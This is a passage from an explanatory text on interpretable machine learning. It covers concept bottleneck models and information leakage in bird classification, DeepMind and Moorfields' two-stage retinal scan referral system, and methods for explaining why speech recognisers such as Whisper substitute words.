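A list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters, which reduces accuracy. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tried to recover that accuracy by giving each concept a list of numbers as well as a score.

For every photograph, the network computes two lists per concept, one for use if the concept is present and one for use if it is absent. It mixes them according to the concept's score p:

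mixed list = p × (list if present) + (1 − p) × (list if absent)

Suppose the lists for "large" are (4, 1) and (0, 3), and p is 0.3. The mixture is (1.2, 2.4), which goes to the final step. If a person corrects p to 1, the final step gets (4, 1) instead. During training, the software makes random corrections like this so that the model learns to respond to them.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that these models are about as accurate as ordinary networks, or better, and gain more from corrections than standard bottleneck models. The drawback is that the user sees only p, although both lists depend on the photograph and can contain information unrelated to size. With 16 numbers for each of 112 concepts, the final step uses 1,792 numbers, while the user sees only the 112 values of p.

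### Concepts from language models

Other versions avoid hand labelling. A language model lists the visible features of each category, and CLIP or a similar model scores how well each photograph matches each feature.

This takes far fewer resources, but it doesn't make the list complete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that these models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in their developers' own tests. They also need concepts that people can put into words and an existing model that can recognise them, which may rule out specialised uses.

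### How a concept score can leak the species

Leakage is information in a concept score that goes beyond what the concept's name says. Suppose ibises and curlews both have curved beaks, and nothing else on the list separates them. The true label is "yes" for both, so it can't help the model choose. But the network could give ibises a score of 0.80 and curlews 0.83, and the final step could compute

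curlew score − ibis score = 100 × (curved beak − 0.815)

This is 1.5 for a curlew and −1.5 for an ibis, so the model gets both right. A person reading the scores can see that both birds probably have curved beaks, but not why the model gives different answers.

Joint training encourages this. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, lowering the score from 0.83 to 0.80 adds about 0.0004 to the usual measure of error, while telling the two birds apart reduces it by about 0.49.

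The leak also spoils corrections. If a birdwatcher looks at an ibis, confirms that its beak is curved and sets the score to 1, the difference jumps to 18.5 and the model wrongly classifies the bird as a curlew.

Espinosa Zarlenga gives a formal definition. Let C be the true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it and Y the species, and let I(A; B) be the amount of information that A gives about B. The concept leaks information about the answer if

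I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, the true label gives no information about which of the two birds it is, and the score settles the matter.

### What the bird labels can support

In the preprint *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the accuracy of concept bottleneck models comes from the concepts.

For each photograph and concept, they first compared the species-wide label with what the original worker had recorded. The two agreed in about 82% of cases. Keeping only the labels that workers were sure of raised this to about 84%, so careless guesses explain little of the disagreement. Sometimes the bird's pose hides the relevant part. More often, the worker saw an attribute that most photographs of the species lack, as can happen when males and females look different.

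This changes what a good concept score means. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would agree with the species-wide labels only 82% of the time. The bottleneck and embedding models in the audit reached about 95%, which requires predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

Next, Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to identify the species in each photograph using only the workers' labels for that photograph. They left out the species-wide labels because each species has a unique set, which a classifier could simply look up. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while published concept models exceed 70%.

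They stress that 37.5% is a reference point, not a ceiling. The workers made mistakes, and a network might legitimately detect that a beak is only slightly curved, which a yes-or-no label can't record. The gap is a reason to look for the source of the extra accuracy, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

### Whether the answer comes from the scores

Saralajew and colleagues then trained probes to predict the species from each model's concept scores. If the model's answer depends only on the scores, a probe should do about as well as the model.

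| Model | Labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Species-wide | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Species-wide | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

Predictions made from only the scores that a user sees are 7 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the embedding model's own predictions. Probes on the model's hidden lists of numbers recovered nearly all of that accuracy, so the missing information is in those lists. The gap is smaller for the standard bottleneck model, and it may only reflect differences in how the probe and the model's final step were trained.

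The last column shows how much the results depend on small differences between scores, such as 0.80 versus 0.83. With species-wide labels, rounding the scores makes almost no difference, because the pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers already identifies the species. With labels for each photograph, the bottleneck model loses 5 points and the embedding model loses 13. Some researchers have proposed rounding as a way to prevent leakage, but it wouldn't help much with the species-wide labels that most bird studies use.

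### Restricting the network to small patches

A concept score can also mislead without any hidden path to the answer. The network might recognise the species from the whole bird and assign the concepts typical of that species. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual network with BagNet, which computes each feature from a small patch of the image. They trained every network on concept labels only and measured how well a probe could identify the species from the concept scores.

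| Network | Species identified from the scores | Correct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole image | 72% | 95.8% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 43% | 90.4% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 32% | 84.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 16% | 76.2% |

Without the wider view, the scores contain far less information about the species. Nobody had trained the network behind the 72% to recognise species. Species-wide concept labels were enough to put that information in the scores, so avoiding joint training doesn't remove the problem. Joint training does make it worse, though, and with 33-pixel patches it raised the 43% to 55% and lowered the share of correct concepts from 90.4% to 70.6%.

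Some of the lost accuracy had come from legitimate evidence, because a small patch can't show the shape of a whole wing. Changing the network may also alter more than the size of the patch. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence of where the information enters, not as an exact measure of how much comes from each source. They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, but I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the figure was only 25% when they trained the same patch network on labels for each photograph.

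### The head as a stand-in for the tail

With BagNet, researchers can trace each concept score to the patch that produced it. The bird collection also records where the beak, wings, tail and other parts are in each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if its strongest patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Part named in the concept | Correctly located, species-wide labels | Correctly located, labels per photograph |
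|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-wide labels, the network mostly used the head to predict concepts about other body parts. This works because the head is very useful for identifying the species, and the species determines all 112 labels. A user told that the bird has a striped tail would reasonably assume that the network found stripes on the tail, but it probably identified the species from the head.

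Earlier heat maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also suggested that a model used the whole bird to predict concepts about its wings or legs, although heat maps alone are weak evidence.

A concept embedding model has no patches to trace, so Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. The concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would not have shown why. Models whose concepts come from language models may have the same weakness, since Saralajew and colleagues cite a study in which the scores kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

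A birdwatcher might look at the tail and correct a score that the network computed from the head. Saralajew and colleagues think this would make the correction's effect unreliable, but they did not test corrections.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, thinks researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. If the list of concepts leaves out something needed for the answer, a model without leakage can't be accurate. For example, such a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" isn't on the list. Since real lists are nearly always incomplete, he argues that the aim should be to control leakage.

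He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is that the leaked part R contains the information about the species Y that the photograph X adds to the true concepts C:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The other condition is that all the model's information about a concept stays in the part of its calculation that a correction changes. A person can then overwrite "curved beak" without disturbing the other information in the model. The ibis and curlew model fails this condition because the same number encodes both the concept and the leaked information.

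To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga replaces all the concept scores with the true labels during training and penalises the model if it still gets the species wrong. The final step then has to learn what the true concepts mean, and uses the leaked information only for what the concepts leave out. Adding this penalty to a concept embedding model increased its training time by about 10%.

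He tested the penalty on the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model trained with the penalty had 500 extra unlabeled units through which information could leak. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with very little leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The model trained with the penalty also improved when he corrected its concepts, while a model with the same extra units but no penalty hardly responded to corrections.

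Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the low-leakage model trained from different random starting points. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the low-leakage model. He sees no reason to prefer the low-leakage model, which is less accurate, since neither model's answers can be fully explained with an incomplete list of concepts.

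I find this more convincing about accuracy than about explanation. The largest weights show which concepts the final step relies on, but not which parts of the image determined those concepts' scores. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of the low-leakage model. Its user knows that the answer came from the 22 scores on the screen, whereas the user of the leaky model can't tell how much came from the 500 unnamed units.

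### A test that would separate the two views

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but want researchers to find its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. They call the bird concepts incomplete, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga calls the full set of 112 complete. This disagreement is mostly about labels. The species-wide labels identify every species by construction, but what a person can see in one photograph often isn't enough to identify the species.

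The important disagreement is about whether corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga's results suggest that a leaky model trained with his penalty will improve as people correct its concepts. The audit suggests that corrections will often fail if the scores come from the wrong part of the bird. The existing bird tests can't settle this because their corrections come from species-wide labels. Each correction gives the model information about the species, so accuracy should rise whether or not the model connects "striped tail" with tails.

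A better test would have people correct the concepts according to what they see in each photograph. The most informative cases would be birds that differ from the usual description of their species, such as a female without the male's bright wings. Accuracy should still rise steadily with each correction if the defence is right, but corrections should help much less, especially for wings and tails, if the critics are right. Researchers could also edit a photograph to change only the wing colour, then check that the wing score changes and the others stay the same. Neither paper reports such a test of a model trained with the penalty.

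### The cost of labels and the limits of a list

Labelling 312 attributes in 11,788 photographs took about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements, and the labels were still too noisy for Koh and colleagues to use directly. Species-wide labels are much cheaper, since an expert could write one list for each species, but they also let a model predict the tail's attributes from the head. An organisation that wants to trust individual concept scores will probably have to pay for labels on individual images.

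The extra labeling work may be easier to justify in medicine. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who is already reading a scan can note a few findings with little extra effort, and that good concepts can reduce the number of scans needed for training.

Rare concepts are hard to use even with a large budget. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 knee findings, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays and including them made the predictions worse. For the birds, they removed any attribute shared by fewer than ten species. The model's explanations therefore can't include a marking found on only one species, even though it may be the first thing a birdwatcher would mention.

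Someone also has to choose which attributes to name. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts and rules written by experts to explain how to identify bees. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on those legs. The software picks the rule that best fits the predicted concepts and the classifier's answer, and shows the user what each concept looks like. This could teach a beginner a lot about bees, but Mirhaji and colleagues say that the chosen rule doesn't reconstruct how the classifier reached its answer, so it can't serve as a faithful rationale explanation.

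Some evidence doesn't fit into a list of words. "Fluid under the retina" can be a concept, but a yes-or-no answer leaves out where the fluid is and how far it has spread, which a doctor may need to know. In such cases, developers can use an intermediate picture instead of a list.

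## Retinal scans diagnosed in two stages

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the AI company DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One neural network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into an intermediate picture, a map of the retina's tissues. A second network uses only this map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently a specialist should see the patient.

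The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures how the layers of the eye reflect infrared light, much as ultrasound measures reflected sound. Each scan shows the macula, the central part of the retina, in 128 slices. The version the system uses has about 29 million points, so a weighted sum of them would be no easier to interpret than a weighted sum of the pixels in a photograph.

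### From scan to map to referral

The system works in three steps:

1. The mapping network gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels. Some labels name normal parts of the eye, others name signs of disease such as fluid under the retina, and three name faults in the image, such as a gap where the patient blinked.
2. Software shrinks the map to about 4.5 million points, so that the next network fits in the computer's memory.
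3. The referral network computes a probability for each of four decisions (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only). It also gives probabilities for individual conditions, such as a hole in the macula.

Eye specialists labelled tissues by hand on 877 scans to train the mapping network. They labelled only about three slices of each scan, which took as much work as labelling 21 whole scans but covered far more patients. The trained network then mapped 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. The referral network learned from these maps, the patients' diagnoses and the correct referral decisions.

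### Why there are five copies of each network

In parts of some scans, even a specialist can't tell which tissue is shown. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of the mapping network, each with different random starting weights and the training scans in a different order. The copies' maps tend to agree where the image is clear and differ where it is ambiguous. The software can play the five maps as a short video, in which the areas where they differ flicker between labels.

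There are also five copies of the referral network, and each one processes all five maps, giving 25 answers that the system averages. Suppose three maps show new blood vessels under the retina, a condition that needs urgent treatment, and two don't. If every copy of the referral network gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 for the first three maps and 0.1 for the others, the average is

(15 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 25 = 0.58

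The average shows that the case is doubtful, but the separate answers are needed to see why. Here the answers change with the map, so the doubt is about what is in the eye. If the five maps were identical and the answers still ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the doubt would be about what the tissues mean for the patient.

Agreement among the five copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all learned from the same hand-labelled scans and can share a mistake. De Fauw and colleagues suggest using disagreement for automatic quality control, but they didn't measure how many wrong referrals it would catch. Insight News' *AI OCT system cuts unnecessary diabetic eye referrals in clinical trial* describes a different system that flags uncertain scans. The system reduced needless referrals by 45%, and none of the patients it didn't refer had the diabetic swelling it screens for. It also checks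 image quality, so the result doesn't show how much the uncertainty flags contributed.

### The referral test

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients. The researchers determined the correct referral from each patient's full records, including information that was unavailable at the first visit. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans.

| Source of the referral, from the scan alone | Wrong referrals |
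|---|---|
| Two-stage system | 5.5% |
| Single network, from scan directly to referral | 5.5% |
| Best two retina specialists | 6.7% and 6.8% |

The other six experts made significantly more mistakes than the system. When the experts could also use a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight came close to the system's error rate. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral. The test was slightly easier than real practice because the researchers left out scans too poor to interpret, which staff would normally retake anyway, and conditions with fewer than ten cases.

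The single network is the most relevant comparison for the ICO's position, because it had no readable stage and was no more accurate than the two-stage system. De Fauw and colleagues gave it the same settings as the referral network, and tuning it separately might have improved it. On this evidence, though, the map required specialists' time but did not reduce accuracy.

### Moving to a different scanner

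All the training scans came from one type of Topcon scanner. De Fauw and colleagues then tested the system on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg scanner, which produces higher-contrast images. The mapping network wrongly labelled some of the newly visible detail as extra layers of the retina, and 46.6% of the referrals were wrong. The five maps of the same eye also differed strongly, which would have warned a user.

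Specialists next labelled 527 slices from 152 Heidelberg scans. The researchers retrained the mapping network on these and the original 877 scans, and left the referral network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4% (four of 116 patients). Five retina specialists, who also had the patients' notes, made between two and four mistakes each.

| Scanner | Test scans | Labelled scans added | Wrong referrals |
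|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 997 | – | 5.5% |
| Heidelberg | 116 | None | 46.6% |
| Heidelberg | 116 | 152 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss | 61 | None | 16.4% |
| Zeiss | 61 | 6 | 9.8% |

The separation between the stages made this possible. In symbols, the system computes

map = f(scan)
referral = g(map)

A new scanner changes what fluid looks like in the image, but fluid in the same place still means the same thing for the patient. Only f has to change, as long as the new f produces the same kind of map. The researchers could therefore keep everything that g had learned from nearly 15,000 scans. A single network has no such dividing line, so its developers can't tell in advance which weights concern the scanner and which concern the disease. (Older speech recognisers also had separate parts that developers could replace one at a time.)

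Besides the 152 scans, De Fauw and colleagues used another 112 Heidelberg scans to choose the settings for the adaptation, and they gave the mapping network a separate entry section for each scanner. Because they tested only 116 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. They didn't try adapting the single network, so the experiment shows that the two-stage system needs few new labels, but not how many the single network would need.

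### One scan and its explanations

An organisation can extract an explanation of how the system failed on one scan. Cloudiness in the eye had weakened the signal from part of the scan. Some copies of the mapping network wrongly marked a partial hole in the macula there, which left the system undecided between a normal eye and a routine referral.

For the rationale explanation, the hospital can show the patient's doctor the map with the supposed hole. The doctor can open that slice of the original scan, notice how faint it is and disregard the suggestion. A heat map might highlight the same spot, but it wouldn't show that the system had labelled the spot a hole.

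In its safety and performance explanation, the hospital can report that the copies disagreed about this patient, which is more specific than the 5.5% error rate. Because the stages are separate, the hospital can also tell where the fault arose. The map was wrong, so the hospital should look for the cause in the mapping network and its 877 training scans.

In another case, an 84-year-old man had advanced macular degeneration without new blood vessels and needed only a routine referral. The system suggested an urgent one because of possible new vessels. The map was more plausible than the referral. It showed material under the retina that suggested such vessels had grown there in the past, so improving the mapping network probably wouldn't have corrected the referral.

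The data explanation can also treat each stage separately. De Fauw and colleagues list how many of the 877 scans contain each label, and some labels have very few examples. Only nine scans contained a mirror artefact, in which tissue from outside the frame appears reflected in the image. For the impact explanation, the researchers scored wrong referrals by the harm each might do, roughly in weeks of lost treatment. The map adds little to the fairness explanation, which needs error rates for different groups of patients, but the paper doesn't give these.

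### What a doctor still cannot check

Both networks are black boxes. A doctor can compare the map with the scan, but can't see why the mapping network assigned a label or how the referral network weighted it. The map shows exactly what the referral network received, but not which of the 4.5 million points affected its output.

A hospital could erase the supposed hole from the map and run the referral network again. Any change in the answer would show how much the hole had affected the original answer. De Fauw and colleagues don't report any tests like this, or whether doctors who see the map catch more of the system's mistakes.

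A list of concept scores can leak the answer through small differences between decimals. The map avoids this by giving each point a single label, and the mapping network learned only from hand-labelled tissue, without any diagnoses. But a label can still depend on everything else in the slice. The network might label a doubtful patch as vessel tissue partly because the rest of the eye looks diseased, and a doctor would wrongly treat the patch as independent evidence.

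The map also discards information. Two areas of retina with different textures look identical once both are labelled "retina". The single network had access to the texture and did no better, so the loss doesn't seem to matter much for these referrals. De Fauw and colleagues accept that it could matter for other conditions, such as glaucoma or dementia, and suggest allowing several labels per point or adding measurements such as the degree of inflammation.

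The system detects two conditions without the referral network. It measures how much of the map is drusen (small deposits under the retina) or epiretinal membrane (thin tissue on its surface), and a doctor can check this step by measuring the same areas. If we pick one patient with drusen and one without, the patient with drusen has the larger measured amount 97.4% of the time. The figure for membranes is 96.6%. These are the two lowest scores among the ten conditions, though small membranes are also hard for people to judge. Nobody appears to have tested whether a short list of rules about tissue volumes could make the referral decision. If it could, only the mapping network would remain opaque.

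### Foundation models for eye images

More recent work relies on foundation models, which are large networks trained once on general data and then adapted to many tasks. Pearse Keane, the eye specialist who led the Moorfields collaboration, later developed one called RETFound with his research group. It learned from 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images by filling in hidden parts. Other researchers then train it further on a smaller number of labelled images.

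It isn't clear that these models are more accurate at referrals. A direct comparison would be hard because neither the two-stage system's full code nor its patient data is public. The closest evidence is still the 2018 tie with the single network, a much less capable kind of opaque model.

Foundation models are clearly more flexible. *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* combines RETFound with OCT scans and clinical records to look for diseases of the blood vessels and brain. The combined model ranked patients correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 90.1% for RETFound with photographs alone. A tissue map would be a poor starting point for this task because its designers would have to know in advance which signs in the eye to label.

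These models can also produce maps. *Multimodal foundation model and benchmark for comprehensive retinal OCT image analysis* leaves a foundation model unchanged and trains an extra network on top of it to outline layers and signs of disease. *FunduSegmenter* adapts RETFound to outline parts of the optic nerve in photographs. But if the diagnosis comes from the foundation model's activations rather than the map, the map may correctly show fluid that played no part in the diagnosis. To get the benefit of the Moorfields design, a developer would have to use the foundation model for mapping and base the diagnosis on the map alone.

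Where a system is split into stages also matters. FOCUS, a Chinese system described in Ophthalmology Times' *AI reach in retinal disease*, also has two stages. The first removes unusable slices, and the second uses a foundation model to make the diagnosis. This split can show that a scan was good enough to use, but not what the system found in it.

### What became of the system

*The human driving AI in ophthalmology* (Jones, 2025) quotes Keane as saying that the 2018 system was "still not in routine use". To become a medical device, research software needs rewriting, clinical evidence and regulatory approval, and someone has to pay for it and accept legal liability. Regulators also want evidence for every scanner a developer claims to support, so labelling 152 scans is only a small part of the work of moving to a new scanner.

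In *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) later tested the system on patients whom UK optometrists suspected of having retinal disease. It could process scans from only 204 of the 396 participants. It supported scanners from only two of the manufacturers, and even then 30% of the images had an unsuitable size or format.

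Among those 204 people, the system recommended referral for 96.4% of those who needed it, but correctly ruled it out for only 20% of those who didn't, which works out at 28 needless referrals among 35 people. The system also chose the wrong urgency for 14.8% of necessary referrals, compared with 2.8% for the human assessors.

Sharma and colleagues then checked the system's answers against its own preset referral rules, and every referral it recommended was correct by that standard. The hospital experts had also considered the patient's history and wishes, information the system didn't have. In *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025), the same researchers say the gap probably reflects the difference between clinical judgement and fixed rules. The system also missed some diagnoses, but misread scans are only part of the problem.

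To prevent most of those needless referrals, the hospital would have to change the referral rules or give the system more information about the patient, because a better map wouldn't be enough. It could do either without retraining the mapping network. Doctors would still need to review the results, since Eye News' *AI can identify treatment gaps for patients with macular disease, study shows* says regulators have approved current AI medical devices only to support decisions.

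## Finding out why a speech recogniser wrote a word

Suppose someone says "She cooked some white lice for dinner tonight" and the transcript reads "white rice". "Lice" and "rice" differ by one sound, and "rice" fits better with "cooked" and "dinner". The software may have matched the sound to the wrong word, or it may have matched the sound correctly and then given more weight to the surrounding words. A developer would fix these faults in different ways, so a useful explanation has to show which one occurred.

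Older speech recognisers calculate the two influences separately, which makes the question easy to answer. Most current ones don't.

### Separate scores for sound and words

An older recogniser looks for the sequence of words W that is most probable given the sound. By Bayes' rule,

P(W given sound) = P(sound given W) × P(W) / P(sound)

P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W that maximises

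P(sound given W) × P(W)

Three separate parts supply these numbers:

- The pronunciation dictionary lists the phonemes, or distinct speech sounds, in each word. "Lice" and "rice" have the same entry apart from the first phoneme.
- The acoustic model estimates how probable the recorded sound would be if someone had spoken those phonemes, which gives P(sound given W).
- The language model estimates how probable the words are as a piece of text, whatever the recording contains, which gives P(W).

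The scores for our example might look like this:

| Candidate | P(sound given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| white lice | 0.030 | 0.00001 | 0.0000003 |
| white rice | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.000012 |

The sound fits "lice" five times as well, but the language model gives "rice" 200 times the probability, so "rice" is 40 times as probable overall. The error came from the language model. The recogniser would have written "lice" if the language model had given "rice" less than five times the probability of "lice".

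A pest-control company could fix this by replacing the language model with one trained on its own reports. It could keep the acoustic model, much as the Moorfields researchers kept their referral network when they moved to a new scanner. If "lice" were missing from the dictionary, the recogniser could never write it, and anyone could find this out by looking the word up.

A language model that counts short sequences of words is also easy to check, because a person can look up the counts for "white lice" and "white rice" in a table. Only the acoustic model remains unreadable, because a person can't follow why it scores one phoneme as a better fit for the recording than another.

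### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

The example sentence has eight words, so writing "rice" for "lice" gives a word error rate of 1/8, or 12.5%. The transcript "She cooked white rice for the dinner tonight" has one wrong word, one missing word and one added word, which makes 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words. All words have equal weight, so omitting "some" raises the rate as much as writing "rice" for "lice".

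In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) say that the most accurate speech recognisers now consist entirely of neural networks, but they give no figures for older systems. They tested the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, on LibriSpeech, a common test collection of people reading audiobooks in English. They measured error rates of 2.1% on the clean recordings and 4.0% on the harder ones.

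Even with those figures, the comparison wouldn't show how much the separate scores reduce accuracy, because Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio and LibriSpeech's own training set has 960. An older system would presumably also have improved with 700 times as much data.

### Why Whisper has no such split

Whisper is an end-to-end model, which means that a single network goes from sound to text. Its first half, the encoder, turns the recording into a list of activations for each short stretch of sound. The second half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each possible token it computes

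P(next token given the sound and the tokens so far)

Sound and context both affect the probability the network gives a word, and the network never separately calculates P(W), the probability of the words before considering the sound. If it gives "rice" 0.7 and "lice" 0.2, a developer can tell that "lice" was the runner-up, but not how much of the difference came from the sound.

Researchers could recover something like the old split if the encoder processed only sound and the decoder only words. But training adjusts both halves together, and nothing forces such a clean division, though many people have assumed it exists.

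### Silencing parts of the recording

An analyst who can't see inside the network can apply LIME's method for photographs to a recording, silencing stretches of sound instead of greying out regions. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used this approach to look for a small part of a recording that is enough to reproduce the transcript. They divided 100 recordings into 32-millisecond frames and silenced random selections of frames. They then ranked the frames by their effect on the transcript and restored them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the recogniser produced the original transcript again.

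When the transcript had to match word for word, the explanations from one of the three ranking methods covered 92% of the frames on average. This is unsurprising, because every word needs its own sound, but it doesn't help explain why the recogniser wrote a particular word. Explanations for different recognisers matched on up to 98% of the frames, but explanations that cover almost the whole recording can't differ much.

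Another method needed only 56% of the frames, but under a looser test that accepted any transcript of roughly similar meaning. Such a test might well accept "lice" in place of "rice", which is the change we want to explain.

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) applied LIME to an easier case, a recogniser that writes phonemes instead of words. They used recordings of 630 people reading the same sentence. Linguists had already marked where each phoneme occurs, so the researchers could check whether LIME ranked the right segment first.

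| Version of LIME | What it silences | Right segment first | Right segment in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Hand-marked segments anywhere | 40% | 62% |
| Sliding window | Hand-marked segments near the phoneme | 49% | 76% |
| Fixed time windows | 70-millisecond pieces near the phoneme | 86% | 96% |

A random ranking puts the right segment first at most 3% of the time, so all three versions do better than chance. But the scoring favours the last row. Nearly 40% of the hand-marked segments overlap more than one time window, and the researchers counted a hit on any of those windows as correct, which they acknowledge makes high scores easier to achieve. A method that often misses by one segment would benefit most.

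The linguists' marks also show where the speaker made the sound, which isn't necessarily the part of the audio the recogniser used. Both improved versions silence only nearby sound, on the assumption that distant sound has little effect on a phoneme, but for "white rice" the effect of distant sound is what we want to find out.

This is also why nobody has a set of correct explanations for whole words. A linguist can mark where the speaker said "lice", but can't mark how much "cooked" and "dinner" contributed to the recogniser writing "rice". Wu and colleagues point out that a recogniser's words may come partly from its knowledge of language, with no direct link to the sound at that moment. The linguist's marks therefore can't show whether an explanation that highlights "dinner" is right.

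To learn more about this error, someone could silence "cooked" and "for dinner tonight" and run the recogniser again. If it writes "lice", but still writes "rice" when they silence other stretches of similar length, the context probably caused the error. The gaps would sound unnatural, so it would be better to record the phrase in several different sentences as well.

### Replacing activations with noise

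In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of context inside the network. They used a speech synthesiser to make 700 sentences, each with an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one, such as "lice" in "white lice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them. Qwen2-Audio, which connects Whisper's encoder to a large language model, did so in 251.

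The researchers then used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a second recording, in this case white noise, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the sentence, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the transcript changes.

They could also mix the two sets of activations:

new activation = (1 − α) × original + α × noise

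With α = 1, the noise replaces the original completely. The components were the main blocks within each layer, and sometimes smaller parts of them.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a context error | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored | 136 (89%) | 176 (70%) |
| Restored through the encoder | 130 (85%) | 171 (68%) |
| Restored through the decoder | 126 (82%) | 147 (59%) |

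Surprisingly, noise in the encoder brings back the spoken word. If the encoder carried only sound, damaging it should make the recogniser rely more on context. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder also carries information about which words are likely, and that this information can outweigh the sound.

The result is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The paper doesn't say exactly when a sentence counts as restored, but the totals imply that one successful component was enough. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers with two main blocks each, so the researchers had at least 64 chances per sentence. If each replacement had only a 3% chance of restoring the word, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed in

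1 − 0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 86%

of the sentences. The real chances are surely not independent, but the example shows that 85% doesn't require any component to work reliably.

The overlap between the two halves raises a similar doubt. If the 136 restored sentences include every success in either half, then 130 + 126 − 136 = 120 of them could be restored through either the encoder or the decoder alone, and only ten needed the encoder. An effect that appears almost wherever the researchers intervene is weak evidence of where the error began. "Lice" was probably a close second in many cases, so any disturbance that weakened "rice" could have restored it.

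It would help to know how often each component succeeded across all 153 sentences, and how often the same replacements spoil the 547 sentences that Whisper got right. If noise turns correct words into wrong ones about as often as the reverse, it probably just changes decisions that were already close.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, repeats the 85% figure as the success rate of putting noise into the encoder, which makes it sound like one reliable intervention. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), however, cites advice to treat patching as evidence that a component contributes in one set-up, not as a complete account of how the model works. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that a component's activations can matter even if the ability comes from somewhere else.

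*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reverses Glazer and colleagues' experiment by starting with a silent recording and adding activations from the real one. This tests which activations are enough to restore an answer, whereas adding noise tests which ones the answer depends on. Researchers who want to locate the cause of "rice" should probably do both.

### What probes can and cannot show

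To support their conclusion about the encoder, Glazer and colleagues trained probes to recognise the category of a spoken word, such as fruit or clothing, from the encoder's activations. Each probe is a weighted sum that separates two categories. Accuracy rose through the layers and averaged 85.6% in the last layer.

This could mean that the encoder represents meaning, but categories also differ in how their words sound. The names of many countries end in "-ia", and many professions end in "-er". Countries were the easiest category to recognise, with an average accuracy of 91%. A fairer test would use words with similar lengths and endings in both categories.

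Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is in the activations, not that the network uses it to choose words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also say in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

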